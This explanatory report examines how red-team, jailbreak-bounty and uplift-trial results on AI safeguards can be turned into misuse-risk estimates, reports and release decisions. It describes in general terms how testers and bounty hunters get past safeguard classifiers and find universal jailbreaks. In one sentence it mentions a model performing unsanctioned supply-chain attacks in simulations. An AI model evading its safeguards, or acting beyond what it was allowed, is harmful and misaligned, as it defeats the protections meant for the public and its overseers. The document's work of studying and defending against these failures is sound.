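*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds chains like this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each chain multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor in one ransomware scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

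Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were within 15% of the experts', but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. In two scenarios, the calculated risk fell when attackers used current AI, partly because the models had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

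### From red-team hours to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could base one on the effort a red team needs to get past the safeguards. The attacker it considers has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

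Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get the model to answer as many of them as possible, in any order. Evaluators grade every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from a version of the model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent evading safeguards to requests fulfilled.

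Banning red-teamers would slow the test down, so the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds hours to their totals to account for this unrealistic advantage. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, which determines how many hours to add.

The next step is to work out how many people the extra hours would deter. A novice with the unguarded model makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r ÷ Q days. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, which comes from the red team's curves. Clymer and colleagues assume that the guarded model gives the same chance of success as the unguarded one, only later:

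p<sub>guarded</sub>(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unguarded</sub>(r ÷ Q)

The expected damage in a year is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people persist before they give up. To find the model's uplift, the developer calculates this damage with the guarded model and subtracts the damage expected in a world without the model.

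As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who gets 100 requests answered has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, the model answers two requests a day. The red team eventually gets the guarded model to answer all 100, but evading the safeguards adds 30 days. Making the same progress without any model takes 120 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes a year |
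|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Guarded model | 80 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Unguarded model | 50 | 40% | 0.8 |

The safeguards cut the model's uplift from 0.7 to 0.2 extra successes a year, a reduction of about 70%. The attack success rate in the same test was 100%, so a report that gave only that rate would not have shown the reduction.

The method can use an overpowered red team, as long as the team is stronger than the novices in every way that matters. The curves then show less effort than novices would need, so the developer overestimates the risk. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay red-teamers based on results and avoid hiring anyone with a financial stake in the release, because a team that doesn't try hard would make the safeguards look better than they are.

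#### The assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | Some harms may take only a few requests |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A more helpful model, or news of a jailbreak, could attract more people |
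| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks, so many could succeed together |
| The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | It could also suggest a more damaging plan |
| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model | They could take a blocked request to another model |
| Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | A burst of answers might be useful before the company reacts |

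Some of these are easy to make conservative. For instance, a developer can assume that novices benefit from more answers a day than they probably do. The number of attempts is harder because it multiplies the whole result, red-teaming provides no evidence about it, and the model may increase it. A developer could choose a very high figure, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no reason. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

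Shared jailbreaks are the most serious problem, because one post can remove the need for the 30 days of effort in the example and raise successes per year from 0.3 to nearly 0.8. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue after release, with access to any jailbreaks people post or sell. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that take only days, which Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

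The safety case also covers only novices following one route to harm. The developer has to argue separately that the model can't add much risk in any other way, such as by helping experts.

### What bounties add

A bounty programme lets a company test its safeguards against people who choose their own methods and earn money only when they succeed. For the bounty that ended without a universal jailbreak, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack its prototype classifiers (filters on a model's inputs and outputs) and offered up to $15,000 for a report. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

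Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions, counting any answer that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. When Anthropic required the full detail of an unguarded model's answers, no report answered more than five. Many of the best-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the grading and were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

If participants found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, finding none in 4,720 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, that one takes at least about 1,600 hours to find on average. A developer could use a bound like that in Clymer and colleagues' model, but it would apply only to the prototype and to people like these participants.

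Both sides in this test had unrealistic advantages. Anthropic told the bounty hunters how the system was designed and usually which of their answers had passed, then let them try again. The defenders used a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could impose on its customers. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, but the bounty hunters had not attacked that version.

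Anthropic also used the results to estimate uplift. It imagined a process with many steps and an attacker who, like the best participant, gets a detailed answer to 60% of questions and a partial answer to the rest. If success required a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The model, which Anthropic calls illustrative, assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker stuck on one step could look for the answer elsewhere, so the chance of success would be higher than this calculation gives.

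Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 lasted only a week and produced a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne, the first person to pass every level with a universal jailbreak would earn $20,000, and the successful teams eventually shared $55,000.

These programmes provide good evidence about whether motivated outsiders can get past safeguards, but not about how many people want to commit a crime. Someone who could earn more by using or selling a jailbreak also has little reason to report it. Anthropic partly addressed this in May 2025, when it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that it would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums. Those reports help show which jailbreaks an unskilled attacker could copy.

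### How good the answers are after a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example because the model spends effort working out a convoluted prompt. If the loss were large, a company could count on it as a kind of safeguard. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested for this loss at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), using 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, and five sets of multiple-choice science questions.

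When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, using its longest reasoning, lost 7.7%. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker who accepts some loss of accuracy can therefore do better with a strong jailbroken model than with a weaker one that needs no jailbreak.

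Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current filter, so the average over all of them doesn't show what an attacker would experience. The real-world risk depends on the quality of the answers from jailbreaks that do get past it. Zhu and colleagues measured this with 25 harmful biology prompts. Some complicated jailbreaks got past the filter 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. AISI's automated attack got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for leading models should not rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse.

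The loss in performance was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on long tasks. They also don't show whether a novice could use a correct answer.

### Trials with novices

Uplift trials directly test how much a model helps people by giving some participants a model and others only the internet. In an early trial, published by RAND in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans than teams without one. Those chatbots were much weaker than today's, and their refusals hindered the teams, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

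Later trials had mixed results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information despite the safeguards, though some had experience testing language models, which many criminals would lack.

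The advantage was much smaller in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

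So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps. If 3% of people could finish some crime without help, a ratio in that interval would mean that about 2% to 8% could finish it with a model, a much narrower range than the 1% to 25% in the invented chain.

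The trial's conditions helped participants in some ways and hindered them in others. The models had no safety classifiers, and Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to acquire materials or avoid attention. But participants could not study outside their sessions or ask another person for help, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

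*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that uplift has no clear meaning until researchers specify the actor and the actor's resources. Hong and colleagues' trial is informative about novices working alone but provides little evidence about a trained biologist, who might need help with only one step. One of the trial's organisers writes in a METR post (2026) that trials with experts will be substantially harder to run.

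#### Results that go out of date

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR counted four new leading models released during the trial. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open weights.

In the RAND study *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.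 Half of the people with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. An estimate of how many people finish an attack, based on the earlier trial, would have been badly wrong within months.

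In the second study, the researchers operated the agents themselves, so it did not repeat the trial. They infer that anyone able to install the software could do the same, which seems reasonable given how little they contributed. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that the targets had no active defenders and that AI may be helping defenders too. The results therefore suggest that many more people could finish such an attack on an undefended system, with a smaller increase, of unknown size, for monitored systems.

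#### From a trial to an outbreak

Even a large uplift in a laboratory does not translate directly into harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial and then estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. A deliberate or accidental outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

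The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

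A fivefold change in one link changed the forecast by much less, partly because other causes of outbreaks would remain. But the forecasts are judgements, and the forecasters had just misjudged the trial. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Learning one trial's result was useful, but it moved the median by much less than that range.

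### What incident reports can and cannot count

Records of real misuse are the only direct evidence of how many people try to misuse AI. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own analyses, criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. They also find that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

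AI companies and national cyber agencies usually see different parts of an AI-assisted attack. A company can count the accounts it banned and read what their owners asked for, but it may never learn whether an attack succeeded. An agency hears from victims, but often can't tell whether the attacker used AI or which model. A rise in banned accounts or victim reports can also result from better detection rather than more misuse.

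A count of zero successful attacks is hard to interpret without a detection rate. If a company would notice every successful attack and finds none in a year, it can be 95% confident that the expected number per year is below three. If it would notice only one in ten, the limit is 30. An attacker who uses a downloaded model on private hardware will not appear in any company's records.

Comparing two incomplete lists of attackers can sometimes help estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a company identifies 40 attackers who used its model, an agency identifies 30, and six people are on both lists. The agency has identified 15% of the attackers the company identified. If it has also identified 15% of all attackers, there are about 200 in total (30 ÷ 0.15), and the two organisations together have found 64 of them.

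The estimate assumes that an attacker on one list is no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. But careless attackers probably end up on both, while skilled ones avoid both, so the true total would be higher than 200. The calculation also requires the company and the agency to match their cases, which they can rarely do from published reports. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity.

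## Reporting the result and using it in a decision

Companies usually have to report a red-team test and act on it before anyone can estimate how many criminals will try the same attack. Most people will hear about the test through a headline, so a good report states which claims the test supports and includes a sentence that stays true when a journalist quotes it alone.

### What a good report contains

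Suppose a company tests a filter meant to stop its chatbot from helping people hack into hospitals. It hires six experts for ten working days and gives them 100 harmful requests. The details below are invented, but their order would suit almost any test.

| Part of the report | The invented test |
|---|---|
| The claim, written down before the test | Experts with inside information and no risk of a ban can get past the filter on at least half of the requests |
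| The conditions record, in brief | 480 hours of work and up to 200 tries per request. The experts saw the filter's scores and a design document. The company suspended bans, which would have closed 37 accounts. The filter was the public version, and no staff were watching for attacks |
| The result as a curve | The experts got past the filter on 2 requests within one try, 11 within 10 tries, 38 within 50 and 71 within 200 |
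| Runs with privileges removed | A second team of equal skill, without the scores or the document, succeeded on 44 requests. A third, which also faced bans, succeeded on 9. Of the first team's 71 successful prompts, 58 still worked from an ordinary account |
| What nobody tested | Languages other than English, more than 200 tries, whether staff would notice an attack, and whether the answers would help a real criminal |
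| The sentence to quote | "Experts with inside information and no risk of a ban got past the filter on 71 of 100 requests, and a similar team with ordinary accounts did so on 9" |

The claim comes first so that readers know which of the later numbers matter most. The curve was still rising at 200 tries, so a team that kept trying would probably have succeeded on more requests. The sentence to quote includes both 71 and 9 because a journalist may well leave out anything the company puts in a second sentence.

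A correct summary of this test would be "Given 200 tries per request, inside information and no risk of a ban, experts got past the filter on 71 of 100 requests." An alarmist might shorten this to "Hackers can beat the chatbot's safety filter 71% of the time", which leaves out the inside information and the suspended bans. It also sounds like the chance of success on each try, but the experts succeeded on only 2% of requests at the first try.

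The third team had no special help and still got past the filter on nine requests. The bigger problem is that 58 of the first team's prompts would work for any customer who got hold of them. It would therefore be wrong to report that "The filter failed only because the testers had help that no criminal will get." A correct version would be "Without special help, a similar team got past the filter on only 9 of 100 requests, but 58 of the prompts the experts found also work from ordinary accounts."

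### What companies and evaluators reported in 2026

The two-sentence abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the Zero Energy tests, uses one sentence to warn that the cyber safeguards were off and that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The abstract omits that a configuration mistake had given the models some access at the start and that no security team was watching. Both facts are public, and a company wondering whether its own network would survive needs them more than the warning about safeguards.

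Some of the press kept the warning. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) put "with safeguards off" in its summary line, but *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) mentioned none of the conditions in its headline or summary line. AISI had better protected an earlier result from misreading by putting the main condition in the title, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). That post also explains that the testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers to measure what it would attempt if nothing intervened.

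Anthropic described the test conditions in unusually useful detail when it released its June 2026 results for Claude Fable 5. According to SC Media, the company's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.8. The attacker had 400 turns and could "rewind" the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The Opus 4.8 result served as a positive control because it showed that the attacker could succeed. Anthropic added that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real hacking, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

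The company also reported that people in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. The same calculation as for Anthropic's earlier bounty puts the average time to find a universal jailbreak at about 330 hours or more. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. To interpret that finding, readers also need to know how much effort went into the search.

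Refusal rates should also be reported with the number of tries. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the remaining 8.5% is the average chance of success per try, an attacker with ten independent tries could succeed on as many as 59% of requests. The rate covers only the model's own refusals, and a real attacker would also face OpenAI's classifiers and account bans.

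A report must also name the version of the model, because companies now release the same model with different safeguards. The two models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A hacking score for Mythos is therefore relevant to what approved customers can do and to what might happen if someone got past Fable's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for capabilities, safeguards and threat models, which helps readers avoid mistaking a capability score for a jailbreak result.

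#### What companies may keep secret

CSET accepts that companies have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests. They may need to protect proprietary data, and revealing how they look for vulnerabilities is a security risk. These reasons justify withholding the prompts that worked, the filter's blocking threshold and the design document, but not how many people took part, how many tries they had or whether the company suspended bans, because an attacker gains almost nothing from those facts.

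The effort figure is a harder case. If a company announces that its filter fails after ten minutes of work, more people may try to break it. The company can reasonably delay publishing the figure until it has fixed the problem, but should then publish the original figure along with the new one. It should also say what kind of information it has removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

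### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models pose, such as helping people carry out large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose whether to sign, sets out one way to comply. The Commission began enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

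Companies that sign must use elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could manage. It must also match how the company expects people to use the model, for example by giving the model the same tools. These requirements set a minimum for the attacker's strength but no maximum. A company worried about organised criminals can't test only against an amateur, but it may test against an attacker stronger than any it expects.

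The code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, so the ten days in the invented test would probably be too short. It says testers should have enough computing power for long runs and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. When a company relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable, it has to test them against attacks such as jailbreaking and retraining.

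Companies could include much of a conditions record in the report they must send to the EU's AI Office. In it, they have to describe how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. They must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also have to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

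A stress test alone is not enough under the code, because companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be qualitative (the code's examples include "moderate" and "unlikely"), so a company could meet this requirement without giving a number that anyone could later check. Companies must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and safeguards that fail.

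The AI Office receives the full report, apart from anything that national security law requires a company to remove. Companies only have to publish a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the code does not specifically require it to list the test conditions, so a reader might learn that a filter resisted attack but not how long testers attacked it.

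Outside comparisons can fill part of this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the code's elicitation requirements. Among other things, it checked whether developers had varied the computing power available to the model, for example by counting the best of five attempts.

### The airport screeners and the "super terrorists"

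A well-known example of dismissing a harsh test comes from American airport security. Undercover red teams from the Department of Homeland Security regularly pose as passengers and try to carry fake bombs and weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. In 2013, an investigator with a fake bomb hidden on his body got through a metal detector and a pat-down at Newark airport. At a congressional hearing that year, the TSA's head, John Pistole, called the testers "super terrorists". He said they knew the agency's protocols exactly and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do".

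Two years later, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 2015) reported that testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, citing officials briefed on a report by the department's inspector general. Defenders of the agency repeated Pistole's argument. They said the testers knew where screeners were least likely to look and terrorists did not (Fortune, 2015).

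The objection is fair if someone uses the result as a forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' success rate runs from about 88% to 99%, but it applies only to people who know what the testers knew. A terrorist who had to guess at the protocols might do much worse.

The testers' inside knowledge is a poor reason to leave the weakness alone. In one of the 2015 TSA tests, a tester set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Inside knowledge can't have mattered much there, because the alarm had already given the screener a reason to search him. An attacker can also learn protocols from former employees, or learn some of them by watching patiently. The TSA could have measured how much the knowledge mattered by also sending testers who knew only what any passenger can see.

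Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson ordered changes in response to the 2015 result. He also moved the TSA's acting head to another job, according to Schneier's *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015). But the changes seem to have had limited effect. In 2017, testers succeeded about 95% of the time at Minneapolis-St. Paul airport, according to Techdirt's *Taking The 'S' Out Of 'TSA'* (2017). That was a single airport, and the tests may have been harder or easier than those in 2015.

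Problems may have persisted because the TSA's leaders did not check whether local officials were making the fixes that covert tests had shown to be necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Not to Red Team* attributes this finding to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit also found that screeners did much better when the TSA's own local staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Perhaps the screeners recognised their colleagues, or the colleagues went easier on them. Either way, a conditions record should state who employs the testers.

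#### A case for less security

The security expert Bruce Schneier drew a different conclusion from the 67 successes. In *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?* (2015), he argued that if screeners miss almost everything and planes are still safe, there can't be much risk of terrorism on planes, so the country should return airport security to its level before the September 2001 attacks.

A rough calculation supports part of this, since it suggests that few people have seriously tried to attack American airports. The agency's defenders said that no terrorist attack on those airports had succeeded since the agency was created in 2001. If so, we can be 95% confident that the expected number of successes over that period was below three. If attackers get past screeners 95% of the time, the expected number of serious attempts was below about 3.2. Even if the testers' knowledge gave them a large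 advantage and ordinary attackers get through only 30% of the time, the limit is ten.

But they may have decided not to try because they expected to be caught. Schneier himself thinks airport security should be good enough to discourage people from building a plot around evading it. Nobody had measured how many plots the screening had discouraged, or how many more there would be under weaker security. The stress test did not forecast that increase, so the same result could support spending more or less, depending on the forecast used.

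### When a stress test is enough to act on

A decision-maker can sometimes decide on a repair without a precise forecast, by judging only whether the chance of an incident is above the break-even chance. If a repair costs C and removes a share r of the risk, an incident would cause a loss L, and p is the chance of an incident in the coming year without the repair, then the repair pays for itself within the year when p × r × L is greater than C. The break-even chance is C ÷ (r × L).

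Suppose the company with the hospital filter has three options, each of which would halve the chance of one kind of incident. A hacked hospital network would cause $500 million in losses, and a wave of scams would cause $1 million.

| Option | Cost | Loss from an incident | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the hacking filter | $200,000 | $500 million | 0.08% |
| Delay the release for two months to rebuild it | $20 million | $500 million | 8% |
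| Retrain the scam filter | $200,000 | $1 million | 40% |

Retraining the hacking filter is worthwhile if the chance of an incident is more than 1 in 1,250. The stress test does not measure that chance. But a team with ordinary accounts got past the filter on nine requests, so the company can no longer assume that the filter will stop nearly everyone. Unless the company has another good reason to think the chance is below 1 in 1,250, it should retrain the filter.

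The delay is a closer decision. To justify it, the company would have to believe the chance of a catastrophe within a year was at least 8%, which it cannot establish from the stress test. A shorter delay might be easy to justify. If waiting a week cost $1 million and also halved the chance of a catastrophe, the delay would break even at an initial chance of 0.4%.

The company also needs a forecast if it can afford only one of the two $200,000 repairs. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a hacked hospital and a 90% chance of a wave of scams. Repairing the hacking filter would prevent an expected loss of $250,000, and repairing the scam filter would prevent $450,000, so the scam filter should come first. If the chance of a hacked hospital were 0.2%, repairing the hacking filter would prevent $500,000 and should come first. No red team can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance, and estimates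 of the whole chain from attempt to harm are usually far less precise than that.

This is also why a company can't justify every repair by pointing to a possible catastrophe. When the possible loss is $500 million, almost any cheap repair seems worthwhile on its own, but a company that finds a thousand such weaknesses would have to spend $200 million to fix them all, so it needs to rank them at least roughly by likelihood.

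Companies also have options between releasing a model as it is and delaying it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would limit the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such measures often cost a company less than a long delay, so it needs less evidence to justify them.

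### False alarms and excuses

Critics can argue that harsh tests cause false alarms. In the earlier illustration, an overpowered attacker succeeded against 95% of acceptable systems, so a company that delayed every release after such a success would delay almost all of them, good or bad. Extra caution can also inconvenience users. Fable 5's safeguards hand a request to a weaker model when they detect possible misuse, which The Hacker News (2026) reports happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes genuine misuse, so it is an upper limit on false alarms, but it still allows up to 50,000 interruptions per million sessions.

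Basing the decision on the wrong attacker's success rate does cause harm, so the company can use the strongest attacker to find weaknesses and a more realistic one to decide whether to delay. Suppose it decides to repair the filter before release if a team with ordinary accounts succeeds on more than 5 of 100 requests. If the requests are independent, a filter that such a team can beat on 3% of requests would exceed that limit about 8% of the time, and one that it can beat on 10% would exceed it about 94% of the time. The company can choose a different limit if a needless delay or the release of a weak filter would do too much harm.

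Others worry that companies will dismiss any result they dislike as "unrealistic", which they could always do because every test has some artificial condition. Setting the limit before the test helps, because a company that dismisses a result over the limit then has to explain why it is breaking its own rule. With a limit of 5, the third team's nine successes would require a repair regardless of how realistic the first team's advantages were.

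The company can also require objections to be specific. Someone who calls a test unrealistic should name the unrealistic condition, say which claim it undermines, and propose a rerun without it. If the attack then fails, the objector was right about that condition, and the company has learned which advantage to keep away from attackers. If nobody has rerun the test by an agreed date, the company should go ahead with the repair. This process is slower than accepting every failure at face value. For an open-weight model, the agreed date has to fall before the release.
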